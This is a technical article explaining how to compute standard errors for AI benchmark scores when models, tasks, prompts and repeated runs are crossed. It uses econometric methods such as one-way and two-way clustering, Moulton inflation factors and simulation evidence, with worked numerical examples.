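# Standard Errors for AI Evaluation Scores That Share Models, Tasks and Seeds

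## Crossed scores and what their standard errors claim

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reports its average score. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or assignments for an agent. Developers and outside testers use the averages to rank models, so they need to know how far an average could be off. They usually measure this with the standard error, but the formula most people learn for it assumes independent observations. Evaluation scores are rarely independent, because the same models answer the same tasks, often several times, and models tend to fail the same tasks. Econometricians have worked for decades with similar data, in panels where the same firms, countries or years appear in many observations, and they have already developed much of what evaluators need.

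Picture the scores as a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. Each cell holds one or more repeated answers, which differ only because the model samples its output at random. Models and tasks are crossed indexes: every task recurs with every model. Tasks and benchmarks are nested, since each task belongs to a single benchmark. A score then splits into parts:

score(m, t, r) = μ + M(m) + T(t) + I(m, t) + e(m, t, r)

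Here μ is the overall mean. The model effect M is the part of a score common to all tasks for one model, and the task effect T is the part common to all models on one task. The interaction I is what remains specific to the pair, as when a generally weak model is good at geometry. The last term, e, varies from one repeated answer to the next. If the parts are uncorrelated with each other, the variance of a score is the sum of their variances, and the covariance of two scores is the sum of the variances of the parts they share. Scores from two models on the same task share T, scores from one model on two tasks share M, and scores for repeated answers in one cell share M, T and I.

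A standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show over many repetitions of the study. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, should contain the true value in 95% of those repetitions (its coverage), and a 5% test should reject a true hypothesis in 5% of them (its rejection rate). No method achieves these rates exactly, and *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon 2026) gives the example of an investigator who would tolerate a rejection rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. All of these quantities are defined only once we specify what changes from one repetition to the next, which could be only the random sampling of the answers or could include the tasks or the models. The same table of scores therefore has several standard errors, each correct for a different claim.

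### From White to clustered standard errors

The textbook formula assumes that all errors have the same variance and that no two are correlated. For right-or-wrong scores the equal-variance assumption fails almost automatically. A model that solves a task half the time produces scores with variance 0.25 on it; at nine times in ten the variance is 0.09. Halbert White's estimator of 1980 lets every observation have its own variance. For a regression with regressors x and residuals û, it estimates the variance of the coefficients as

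(X′X)⁻¹ · [ Σᵢ ûᵢ² xᵢxᵢ′ ] · (X′X)⁻¹

which econometricians call a sandwich, with the bracket as its filling. An average is a regression on a constant, and there the formula collapses to the sum of squared residuals over N², almost exactly the textbook answer. So White's correction leaves the standard error of an average score about where it was. It still assumes that the errors are uncorrelated.

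Clustering changes the middle term of the sandwich. A cluster is a group of scores whose errors may be correlated, such as all scores on one task. Liang and Zeger (1986) and Arellano (1987) proposed summing û·x within each cluster before squaring, which includes the cross-product of every pair of scores in the cluster. Residuals that share a sign then add up instead of being treated as independent. MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *When and How to Deal with Clustered Errors in Regression Models*, describe the most widely used version, which multiplies the sandwich by G(N − 1)/((G − 1)(N − K)) for G clusters, N observations and K coefficients. It takes critical values from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, so with 20 clusters a 95% confidence interval extends 2.09 standard errors on either side of the estimate rather than 1.96. For an average over clusters of equal size, the standard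 error is the standard deviation of the G cluster averages divided by √G.

Clustering has become routine in economics. By MacKinnon's count, roughly half of the papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2021 and 2025 mentioned clustered standard errors. The method allows any correlation and unequal variance within clusters, but it assumes that different clusters are uncorrelated. MacKinnon warns that when they are correlated, every one-way method fails, even in large samples. A score table can violate this assumption whether scores are clustered by model or by task, because different model clusters share tasks and different task clusters share models. Two-way clustering allows for both sources of correlation by adding the two one-way variances and subtracting the overlap.

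How much does it cost to ignore clusters? Brent Moulton worked out an answer in 1986 for the case in which a single random effect shifts every member of a cluster equally. With n scores in each cluster, the true variance is

1 + ρx·ρu·(n − 1)

times the conventional one. Here ρu is the correlation between the errors of two scores in the same cluster, and ρx is the same correlation for the regressor of interest. The standard error is off by the square root.

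In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlation between two runs on the same problem had a median of 0.744 across models. For a plain average, ρx equals 1 because the constant never varies, so the variance factor is 1 + 0.744 × 4 = 3.98. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent would therefore make the interval 1.99 times too narrow for a claim about new problems. Zhou and colleagues also measured this shortfall directly, by resampling problems and then runs within problems, and found a median of 2.05.

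The factor gets much larger when the regressor describes the whole cluster. *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (Moulton, 1990) describes economists who merged data on industries, occupations or places with records of individuals and then treated the individuals' errors as independent. An evaluator makes the same mistake by regressing task-level scores on a property of the model, such as its training compute, and treating the errors as independent. All of a model's scores share that value, so ρx is again 1. With 500 tasks per model and a correlation of only 0.08 between the errors of one model's scores, the factor is 1 + 0.08 × 499, or about 41, and the conventional standard error is too small by a factor of 6.4.

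The factor can also fall below 1. This happens when a regressor takes each of its values equally often inside every cluster, which makes ρx slightly negative. Paired differences, in which two models face the same tasks, gain precision for the same reason. Unequal cluster sizes make the inflation worse. The general formula, as given by MacKinnon and Webb, replaces n − 1 with the mean cluster size minus 1, plus the ratio of the variance of the sizes to their mean. If reading passages have five questions on average but the number varies with a variance of 25, that term is 9 instead of 4.

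Moulton's formula assumes one common shift per cluster, but real data often have other correlation within clusters. MacKinnon and Webb describe a 2004 check by Bertrand and colleagues, who randomly assigned imaginary laws to US states and years and tested for their effect on real earnings data. Since the laws were imaginary, a valid 5% test should have found an effect about 5% of the time. Tests that did not cluster by state found one far more often, even though the regressions included a separate constant for every state and every year. The constants had absorbed the common shift, but the remaining correlation still made the tests invalid, even with a sample of more than 500,000.

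### Errors built from several indexes

Clustered standard errors leave the correlation inside a cluster unspecified. The other approach writes down where it comes from, as the formula for the score table did. Matyas (2017), in *The Econometrics of Multi-dimensional Panels*, collects this work for data with three or more indexes. Much of it grew out of international trade, where an observation is the flow from an exporter i to an importer j in year t. The most general of the volume's three-index models with random effects is

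y(i, j, t) = x(i, j, t)′β + p(i, j) + q(i, t) + s(j, t) + e(i, j, t)

The first term contains the measured explanatory variables. The component p(i, j) is the same for a pair of countries in every year, and may reflect a shared border or colonial past. The component q(i, t) captures shocks to the exporting country in one year, such as a recession that affects all its exports, and s(j, t) does the same for the importer. A simpler model has one component each for exporter, importer and year. Each component has its own variance, and the covariance between two observations is the sum of the variances of the components they share.

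An evaluation that puts several prompt wordings to every model on every task has the same layout.

| Trade panel | Evaluation | What the component captures in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Model | General ability |
| Importer | Task | General difficulty |
| Year | Prompt | A wording that helps or hurts everywhere |
| Exporter and importer | Model and task | A model's particular strengths and gaps |
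| Exporter and year | Model and prompt | A model's sensitivity to a wording |
| Importer and year | Task and prompt | A wording that suits some tasks only |

Repeated answers come below all of these, as the residual error. The analogy is imperfect because the same countries appear as both exporters and importers, and no country exports to itself, whereas a model never appears as a task. Years also have an order, and one year's shock often carries over to the next, while prompts are unordered. The practical problems are similar, though. Almost all the panels surveyed in the volume have gaps, and their indexes tend to be short, with a few dozen countries or ten to twenty years. Public leaderboards also have many empty cells and few models.

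Three single indexes and three pairs give six possible components, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to include or omit them. Most applied studies in the survey use one of the simpler combinations. A "large" sample can also mean many exporters, many importers, many years or any combination of these, which makes seven cases, and an estimator that converges in one case may not converge in another. For example, the estimated effect of a single exporter becomes exact only as the number of importers or years grows. Similarly, a model's average score becomes exact as the number of tasks grows, but adding tasks provides no information about untested models.

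Econometricians can estimate each component as a separate constant, called a "fixed effect", or treat it as a random draw and estimate only its variance. Balázsi, Baltagi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Models*, note that the main advantage of random draws is that the number of parameters does not grow with the sample. Estimating a component as a fixed effect does not settle whether the claim concerns only the levels observed. Bertrand and colleagues, for example, included a constant for every state in their regressions and still needed to cluster their standard errors by state.

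### Fixed and sampled indexes

An index is fixed when the claim concerns only the levels in the data, and sampled when those levels stand for a wider population. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on the study's design. Clustering is right when the investigator sampled clusters from a larger population, because then there are clusters the data do not contain, or when the assignment of a treatment is correlated within clusters. The paper rejects economists' long-standing justification, correlated errors, because it cannot explain why one should not cluster the data from a randomized experiment. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives the practical consequence for a treatment randomized across individuals in a clustered sample. The conventional standard error is appropriate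 for the average effect among the people in the sample, and the clustered one for the average effect in the population, including clusters that were not sampled.

Suppose 20 models each answer 500 tasks five times, which makes 50,000 answers. Let the variance components be 0.02 for models, 0.08 for tasks, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.10 for repeated answers. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a right-or-wrong score when half of all answers are right. The quantity of interest is the grand mean, the average of the whole table. It equals μ plus the average of 20 model effects, 500 task effects, 10,000 interactions and 50,000 answer-level errors. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by their number, so if models and tasks are both samples the grand mean has variance

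0.02/20 + 0.08/500 + 0.05/10,000 + 0.10/50,000 = 0.001 + 0.00016 + 0.000005 + 0.000002 = 0.001167

and its standard error is the square root, 0.034. Nearly all of it comes from the 20 models.

If the claim is about these 20 models, the same models appear in every repetition and their effects are constants, so the first term drops out. The interaction term stays, because even the same models would have different strengths and gaps on new tasks. The remaining variance is 0.000167, and the standard error falls to 0.013. If the tasks are fixed too, the task effects and interactions are also constants. Only the randomness of the answers remains, with a variance of 0.10/50,000 = 0.000002 and a standard error of 0.0014. Treating all 50,000 answers as independent gives a variance of 0.25/50,000 = 0.000005 and a standard error of 0.0022.

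| What counts as a draw | Standard error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models, tasks and answers | 0.034 | How well do models like these do on tasks like these? |
| Tasks and answers | 0.013 | How well would these 20 models do on other tasks like these? |
| Answers only | 0.0014 | How much would the average move if the same models did the same 500 tasks again? |
| Each answer on its own | 0.0022 | None about this table |

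The standard error of 0.0022 would be right for a study that drew a new model and a new task for each of its 50,000 answers. It is wrong for this study, whether models and tasks are treated as sampled or fixed. A 5% test that uses it would reject a true hypothesis about 90% of the time if models and tasks are both sampled, and 73% of the time if only tasks are. If both are fixed, the standard error is too large, and the test would reject a true hypothesis about 0.2% of the time.

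One-way clustering treats either the tasks or the models as sampled and the other as fixed. Clustering by task compares the 500 task averages. Each average includes the same 20 models, so the model effects cancel in the comparison, and the result is 0.013, the standard error for fixed models and sampled tasks. Clustering by model gives 0.032, which is right for sampled models and fixed tasks. Each standard error is too small only when used for a claim about both the population of models and the population of tasks.

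The variance terms also show that adding models would help more than adding tasks. With both indexes sampled, doubling the tasks to 1,000 reduces the standard error from 0.034 to 0.033, while doubling the models to 40 reduces it to 0.026. With 20 models, even unlimited tasks and answers could not bring it below √(0.02/20), or 0.032. MacKinnon and Webb make the point generally, that if the number of clusters is fixed and the correlation within them does not die out, an estimate does not converge to the true value, however many observations the clusters contain.

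### Which claim evaluators make

Evaluations usually make claims about one named model, and few report a grand mean over models. The model is then fixed, and the standard error depends on whether the tasks are fixed too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of one model's scores into two parts. "Data variance" is the variance across tasks of the model's expected score, and "prediction variance" is the average variance of its answers to a given task. In the worked example, the data variance is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and the prediction variance is 0.10. One model's average over 500 tasks, with five answers each, then has a standard error of √((0.13 + 0.10/5)/500) = 0.017 for new tasks and √(0.10/2,500) = 0.0063 for the same tasks. Pooling the 2,500 answers gives 0.0096, which is again wrong in both cases.

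Zhou and colleagues found this double error in their programming data. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems. It was also 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems themselves, because pooling counted lasting differences in difficulty as run-to-run noise. They also found that when problems are sampled, even infinitely many runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14% compared with a single run, since only new problems can reduce the variance that comes from differences between problems.

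NIST's *New Report*, which announced the US standards agency's guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes the two targets as "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A common way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy even when the data don't show which has higher generalized accuracy.

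Some benchmark papers state their choice. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical super-population of language-education tasks and scores each over three runs, so its standard error has a between-task part and a within-task part. "Hypothetical" is accurate, because hardly anyone draws benchmark tasks at random from a list of all possible tasks. Zhou and colleagues took all the most recent public problems on the site within a certain window, and for that reason they call the population reading of their own interval an idealisation. The standard error for sampled tasks covers chance variation in which of many similar tasks were drawn, but not the possibility that the benchmark contains the wrong kind of task.

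The same choice between random and fixed arises for other parts of an evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, repeated runs and prompt wordings as random, provided the wordings all measure the same thing. It treats the model, the scoring method and the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) as fixed. Averaging over more items or wordings shrinks the random parts of the error, but not the effect of having picked one temperature. The paper recommends reporting that effect separately, as a sensitivity of the result.

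The choice can decide whether a ranking is reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 benchmarks for agents, in which each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. They measured reliability as the share of variance in the observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 when they treated each combination of model and scaffold as a fixed system, but from 0.15 to 0.84 when they ranked the models themselves and treated scaffolds as a sampled index. Most of the benchmarks they drew from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results, had only two scaffolds, and none had more than three. With so few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most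 0.10.

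## Two-way clustered standard errors and the tests that established them

A claim about both new models and new tasks needs a standard error that allows for correlation along both indexes. Researchers in three fields independently worked out the same one. Two biostatisticians, Miglioretti and Heagerty (2003), were the first, in *Marginal Modeling of Multilevel Binary Data with Time-Varying Covariates*, which studied the accuracy of mammograms. Each radiologist reads mammograms from many women, and different radiologists may read the same woman's mammograms over the years, so neither index is nested in the other. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) gave econometricians a version for any number of indexes in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, which they first circulated in 2006 and published in final form in 2011. In finance, Thompson (2009) derived the formula for panels of firms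 in *Simple Formulas for Standard Errors that Cluster by Both Firm and Time*, after posting an early draft at about the same time as Cameron and colleagues.

### Which pairs of scores count

The variance of an average of N scores with errors u is

(1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ)

with one term for each of the N² ordered pairs of scores, including each score paired with itself. The covariances are unknown, so an estimator replaces them with products of residuals, ûᵢûⱼ. It cannot use all N² products, because residuals around an average sum to zero and the products then sum to zero as well. It has to keep the products for pairs that could be correlated and drop the rest. White's estimator keeps only each score paired with itself. Clustering by model keeps all pairs that share a model, and two-way clustering keeps all pairs that share a model, a task or both.

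Standard software can calculate this from one-way results. If we add the pairs that share a model to the pairs that share a task, we count those that share both twice, so we subtract them once:

V(two-way) = V(model) + V(task) − V(model and task)

Each term on the right is an ordinary one-way clustered variance, and the last treats every cell of the table as a cluster. An analyst runs the same regression three times, changing only the cluster variable, and then combines the variances. The coefficients are the same each time. In a regression, the products use û·x rather than û, as in the one-way sandwich.

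Thompson writes the last term as White's variance, which is correct when each firm appears once per period, or each model answers each task once. If models answer tasks repeatedly, the last term must be clustered by model-task cell. Otherwise, products of residuals from different answers in the same cell are counted twice. If the indexes are nested, as tasks are in benchmarks, the task term and the last term cancel, leaving the variance clustered by benchmark.

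With G models, H tasks and one answer per cell, two-way clustering keeps a share 1/G + 1/H − 1/(GH) of all pairs of answers. With 20 models and 500 tasks, this share is 5.2%. The theory of Cameron and colleagues requires the share to shrink towards zero, so the numbers of models and tasks must both grow.

### A table small enough to work by hand

Suppose model A scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on four tasks, model B scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and model C scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and subtracting it gives the residuals:

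| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

Without clustering, we square the twelve residuals and add the squares. To cluster by model, we instead add the squares of the three row sums, and to cluster by task, we add the squares of the four column sums. We then divide each total by N² = 144 to get the variance of the mean, omitting small-sample factors.

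| Clustering | Sum of products | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.0047 | 0.069 |
| By model | 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.0022 | 0.047 |
| By task | 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.80 | 0.0125 | 0.112 |
| Two-way | 0.32 + 1.80 − 0.68 = 1.44 | 0.0100 | 0.100 |

The two-way standard error is smaller than the one clustered by task, although it allows for more correlation, because clustering by model adds 0.32 and the correction for overlap subtracts 0.68. The difference, −0.36, is the sum of the products of deviations from the mean for different tasks within the same model. This sum is negative because every model scores above the mean on the easy tasks and below it on the hard ones.

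That pattern comes from using residuals in place of errors. The errors of two randomly drawn tasks are unrelated because each is a deviation from the population mean. Residuals are deviations from the mean of these four tasks, so if some tasks are easier than average, others must be harder. When we sum a model's residuals, the task effects cancel, but they remain in the overlap term. Subtracting that term therefore removes task variance that the model-clustered term doesn't include, and it removes some model variance in the same way.

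In a table this small, the shortfall matters. Model and task effects account for every score, with no interaction, so we can estimate their variances directly, at 0.01 for models and 0.067 for tasks. The variance of the mean is then 0.01/3 + 0.067/4 = 0.02, and its standard error is 0.141. The usual small-sample factors raise the two-way standard error only to 0.122. The shortfall is negligible in the earlier example with 20 models, 500 tasks and five answers per cell. With the same small-sample factors, the two-way variance there is on average 0.001007 + 0.000167 − 0.000017 = 0.001157, against a true value of 0.001167. Both give a standard error of 0.034.

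The two-way variance estimate can also be negative, because the subtracted term can exceed the sum of the two one-way terms. Suppose two models attempt two tasks, and each solves only the task the other fails. The residuals are 0.5 and −0.5 for one model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the other. Every row and column sums to zero, so both one-way variances are zero, and the two-way variance is (0 + 0 − 1)/16 = −0.0625. Statisticians call such a table degenerate because its row and column effects contribute nothing and the interaction dominates. The normal approximation can also fail in such cases. Cameron and colleagues rarely found negative variances in practice, and mainly when there were very few clusters and no real need for two-way clustering. When the variance is negative, they suggested using the largest one-way standard error.

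### Three indexes and more

If an evaluation also samples prompts, two scores may be correlated because they share a model (M), a task (T) or a prompt (P). The variance then has seven terms:

V = V(M) + V(T) + V(P) − V(M,T) − V(M,P) − V(T,P) + V(M,T,P)

Here V(M,T) clusters by combinations of model and task, and the other combined terms are defined the same way. The formula counts each pair of scores that shares a model, task or seed exactly once. A pair that shares only a model is added once, in V(M). A pair that shares only a model and a task is added in both V(M) and V(T), then subtracted once in V(M,T). A pair that shares all three is added three times, subtracted three times and added back once in the last term.

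With D indexes, the formula has 2^D − 1 terms, one for each combination of indexes. It adds the terms for combinations with an odd number of indexes and subtracts those with an even number. Four indexes, such as models, tasks, prompts and judges, need 15 terms. The number of clusters required also grows, though more slowly. If every index has G levels, the share of related pairs is roughly D/G. In the published article, Cameron and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, D times as many clusters per index as one-way clustering needs.

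Miglioretti and Heagerty, in *Marginal Modeling of Nonnested Multilevel Data using Standard Software*, applied the seven-term formula to 62,226 mammograms that had led to a recall for further tests, from 57,015 women, 169 radiologists and 56 facilities. They estimated how the odds that a recalled woman had cancer varied with the number of mammograms her radiologist read each year. The odds ratio was 0.61 for radiologists who read 2,501 to 4,000 a year, compared with those who read more. Its 95% interval was 0.51 to 0.72 when all mammograms were treated as independent, and 0.42 to 0.89, or 2.2 times as wide, with three-way clustering. Clustering by woman alone changed almost nothing, because 92% of the women appeared only once.

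### Simulations with known errors

Cameron and colleagues tested the two-way estimator on artificial data, where they knew the true coefficients. The clusters were abstract, but the design is easier to follow if we call them models and tasks. Each data set had one outcome per cell and two regressors. They generated the errors in three ways:

- Independent errors, with regressors that were also independent across cells.
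- Two-way random effects. Each error was the sum of a model effect, a task effect and a cell-specific part, all with variance 1, so two errors that shared one index had a correlation of 1/3. One regressor contained a component common to all of a model's cells, and the other a component common to all of a task's cells.
- Unequal variances. The random effects and regressors were the same, but the variance of the cell-specific part equalled the absolute product of the two regressors.

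In most designs they generated 2,000 data sets and tested, at the 5% level, whether each of the two coefficients equaled its true value. With that many repetitions, a valid test should reject between 4% and 6% of the time. They compared two-way clustering with the conventional formula, one-way clustering by model, and a Moulton-type correction, which assumes random effects with constant variances, estimates those variances and builds the standard error from them. The two-way rates below use critical values from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom one less than the smaller number of clusters. Each entry gives the rejection rate in percent for the model regressor, then the task regressor.

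| Standard error | Models × tasks | Independent errors | Two-way random effects | Unequal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 × 100 | 4.7 / 5.1 | 62.2 / 60.4 | 11.3 / 9.8 |
| Clustered by model | 100 × 100 | 4.9 / 5.3 | 5.8 / 67.9 | 6.4 / 11.5 |
| Moulton-type | 100 × 100 | 4.7 / 5.2 | 5.3 / 3.6 | 9.0 / 8.5 |
| Two-way | 100 × 100 | 4.9 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 5.1 | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| Moulton-type | 10 × 10 | 4.4 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 6.6 | 13.8 / 13.2 |
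| Two-way | 10 × 10 | 9.9 / 11.5 | 12.6 / 13.4 | 12.3 / 11.8 |

With random effects, the conventional test rejected a true hypothesis about 60% of the time in the large table. With 20 models, adding tasks raised its rejection rate for the model regressor from 34.0% at 20 tasks to 50.8% at 50 and 62.9% at 100. The rate for the task regressor stayed between 32% and 34% because each task still had only 20 scores.

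The Moulton-type correction did best in that design because its assumptions were exactly true. It estimates only a few variances, so it worked even with 10 clusters per index. When the variances differed, it failed at every table size, rejecting at least 8.5% of the time. Two-way clustering makes no assumption about the variances, and its rejection rate came close to 5% in large tables. Evaluation data also have unequal variances, and anything that predicts the chance of a correct answer, such as a model's training compute, will usually predict the variance as well.

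With 10 models and 10 tasks, tests using two-way clustering rejected 12.6% of the time for the model regressor under random effects, more than twice the target rate. With critical values of 1.96, they would have rejected 17.4% of the time. Increasing the number of tasks to 100 lowered the model regressor's rate from 12.6% to 9.2%. The task regressor's rate was 4.6% with 10 models and 100 tasks, so a table with few models can still support inference about a property of tasks.

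Two-way clustering over-rejected in the small table even when the errors were independent. Thompson attributes this to noise in the standard error. In his simulation with 10 firms, 10 periods and independent errors, the two-way standard error had a standard deviation of 3.2% across samples, compared with 1.4% for White's. This noise raises the rejection rate because the t statistic divides by the standard error, so an underestimate raises the statistic by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Thompson concludes that an analyst who will accept rejection rates of up to 10% needs at least 25 clusters along each index to use two-way clustering.

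These simulations used continuous outcomes and one observation per cell. The 2011 article by Cameron and colleagues adds a test with 30 by 30 clusters and up to 1,000 observations per cell. The estimator still performed well, which is reassuring for tables with repeated answers. Miglioretti and Heagerty simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 30 healthcare providers, 50 neighbourhoods and one to five patients for each combination. They note that a study in which several radiologists read the same images has the same structure. An evaluation in which several models answer the same tasks has it too. In their logistic regressions, clustering by provider alone produced 95% intervals that covered the true effect of a neighbourhood characteristic only 44% of the time. Clustering by neighbourhood alone gave 61% coverage for a provider characteristic, and two-way clustering gave 94% for both.

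### Imaginary laws and real wages

Real errors may not follow any of these designs, so Cameron and colleagues extended the imaginary-law experiment of Bertrand and colleagues to two indexes, state and year. They took the errors from the actual earnings of 1,358,623 employed women, recorded from 1979 to 1999 in 50 states, and invented a law with no effect. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew one random number for each state and one for each year. The law applied in a given state and year if the state's number plus a third of the year's number was positive. This made the law correlated over time within a state and, more weakly, across states within a year.

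With White's standard errors, a 5% test found an effect of the imaginary law in 92.8% of runs. Clustering by state reduced this to 17.1%, and clustering by year to 17.6%. Clustering by each combination of state and year gave a higher rate, 31.0%, because it ignored both the persistence within states and the shocks that states share. Two-way clustering gave the lowest rate, 8.9%. Part of the remaining excess over 5% comes from using the critical value 1.96 with only 21 years. If the statistic followed a t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, that critical value would produce a rate of 6.4%.

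The advantage of two-way clustering disappeared when the regression included a separate constant for every state and every year. All the clustered standard errors then gave rates between 6.1% and 10.2%, and two-way clustering gave the highest. The year constants had absorbed most of the correlation between states, which left little for clustering by year to correct.

In the 2011 article, Cameron and colleagues changed the experiment so that constants could not do this. They drew 50 states at random for each run, placed them in order and gave the law a component that was similar for neighbouring states in the order, rather than equal for all states in a year. They also added a small artificial wage shock of the same kind. These are the rejection rates from both versions, in percent:

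| Standard error | 2008, no controls | 2008, state and year constants | 2011, no constants | 2011, state and year constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8 | 27.0 | 91.6 | 79.0 |
| Clustered by state and year cell | 31.0 | 6.1 | 19.8 | 13.9 |
| Clustered by state | 17.1 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Clustered by year | 17.6 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Two-way | 8.9 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

All but the first column also control for age and education. Only two-way clustering stayed near or below 10% throughout. An evaluator who includes a constant for every task faces the same uncertainty about what it absorbs. The constant removes difficulty common to all models, but not the correlation between a few models that fail the same tasks because they were trained on the same data.

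### When an index matters

In the random-effects simulation, clustering by model was enough for the model regressor (5.8%), although the errors were also correlated within tasks. For the task regressor, the same standard error was slightly worse than no clustering at all (67.9% against 60.4%). Thompson's algebra explains why. An analyst who clusters by model and ignores tasks leaves out the covariances

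Cov( x(m,t)·u(m,t), x(m′,t)·u(m′,t) )

for different models m and m′ on the same task t, where x is the regressor's deviation from its mean. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, the covariance is zero. It is also zero if their errors are correlated but the regressor takes unrelated values for the two models. An index therefore matters for a coefficient only if both the regressor and the error are correlated along it.

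An average is a regression on a constant, which always meets the condition on the regressor, so its standard error must account for every sampled index (model, task or seed) with correlated errors. A regression of scores on training compute needs clustering by model, but task difficulty cancels if every model answers every task, because each task then has the same mix of high-compute and low-compute models. A regression on a property of tasks, such as how long they take a human, needs clustering by task instead. A regression that includes both compute and a task property needs two-way clustering to get both standard errors right.

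Cameron and colleagues give an example with real data. The economist Joni Hersch had regressed the wages of 5,960 men on the injury rates of their industries and of their occupations, but could cluster by only one of the two at a time. These are the standard errors of the two coefficients:

| Clustering | Industry injury rate | Occupation injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (White) | 0.397 | 0.260 |
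| By industry | 0.643 | 0.251 |
| By occupation | 0.486 | 0.363 |
| Two-way | 0.702 | 0.357 |

Most of the increase in each coefficient's standard error comes from clustering by that coefficient's own index. The industry coefficient's standard error also rises with clustering by occupation, because some occupations are concentrated in dangerous industries, so the industry injury rate is correlated within occupations. For the occupation coefficient, the two-way standard error is slightly smaller than the one clustered by occupation, as in the 3-by-4 table, because clustering by industry gives a smaller standard error than White's formula.

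The rule is an approximation. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Recent Developments in Cluster-Robust Inference*, point out that, strictly, the product x·u must be correlated within clusters for clustering to matter. This affects the compute regression if some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than other tasks do. On such a task, high-compute models score above the regression line and low-compute models below it, so their errors have opposite signs. Their values of x also have opposite signs, so x·u is positive for both. The products are then correlated within tasks even though task difficulty cancels. The estimated effect of compute therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, and clustering by model alone does not account for this.

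Thompson notes that, other things equal, clustering matters more along the index with fewer levels, because each of its clusters contains more pairs. In a table of 20 models and 500 tasks, ignoring the model index leaves out 20 × 500 × 499 = 4,990,000 products of different scores, while ignoring the task index leaves out 500 × 20 × 19 = 190,000. Two-way clustering therefore makes the most difference when the two indexes have similar numbers of levels, or when different coefficients depend on different indexes.

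Even two-way clustering assumes that scores that share neither a model nor a task are uncorrelated. In finance, this assumption fails when a recession affects different firms in successive years. Thompson adds terms for such lagged correlations, but his simulations suggest that the terms need 50 to 100 periods to work well. In an evaluation, two models from one developer may share a weakness in geometry, so their scores may be correlated even on different geometry problems. Clustering by developer and by type of problem would allow for this, but would leave fewer clusters in both dimensions.

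## When interactions between models and tasks break the normal approximation

The normal approximation behind two-way clustered tests usually becomes more accurate as the numbers of models and tasks grow. Menzel (2021), in *Bootstrap With Cluster‐Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, found an exception that does not occur with one-way clustering. If scores that share a model or a task are uncorrelated but still dependent, the distribution of the average score may stay far from normal however many models and tasks there are, and the usual variance estimate may not converge to the true value.

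### Models with different specialities

Imagine a benchmark whose tasks range from pure algebra to pure geometry. Let b(t) be positive for tasks that lean towards geometry and negative for tasks that lean towards algebra, and let a(m) be positive for models that are better at geometry. Suppose that each score depends only on how well the two match:

score(m, t) − μ = a(m) · b(t)

Let a and b be independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Then all models are equally good on average across the population of tasks, and all tasks are equally hard on average across the population of models. The earlier two-by-two table, in which each model solved only the task the other failed, is a small example. Two scores from the same model are uncorrelated because their tasks are unrelated. They are still dependent, because a strong specialist scores far from the mean on both tasks and a generalist scores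 close to it on both.

With G models and H tasks, the double sum in the average factors into two single averages:

mean − μ = (1/(GH)) · Σₘ Σₜ a(m)·b(t) = ā · b̄

Multiplying by √(GH) gives a quantity whose variance is 1 at every table size:

√(GH) · (mean − μ) = (√G · ā) · (√H · b̄)

By the central limit theorem, the first bracket tends to a standard normal variable Z₁ as the number of models grows, and the second to another, Z₂, as the number of tasks grows. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent because the models and tasks are independent of each other. The standardized mean therefore tends to Z₁·Z₂, which is not normal, so adding models and tasks does not remove the problem. The product has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal variable with the same variance. Even with the true standard error, a 5% test would reject a true hypothesis 6.5% of the time, and a 1% test 3.2% of the time.

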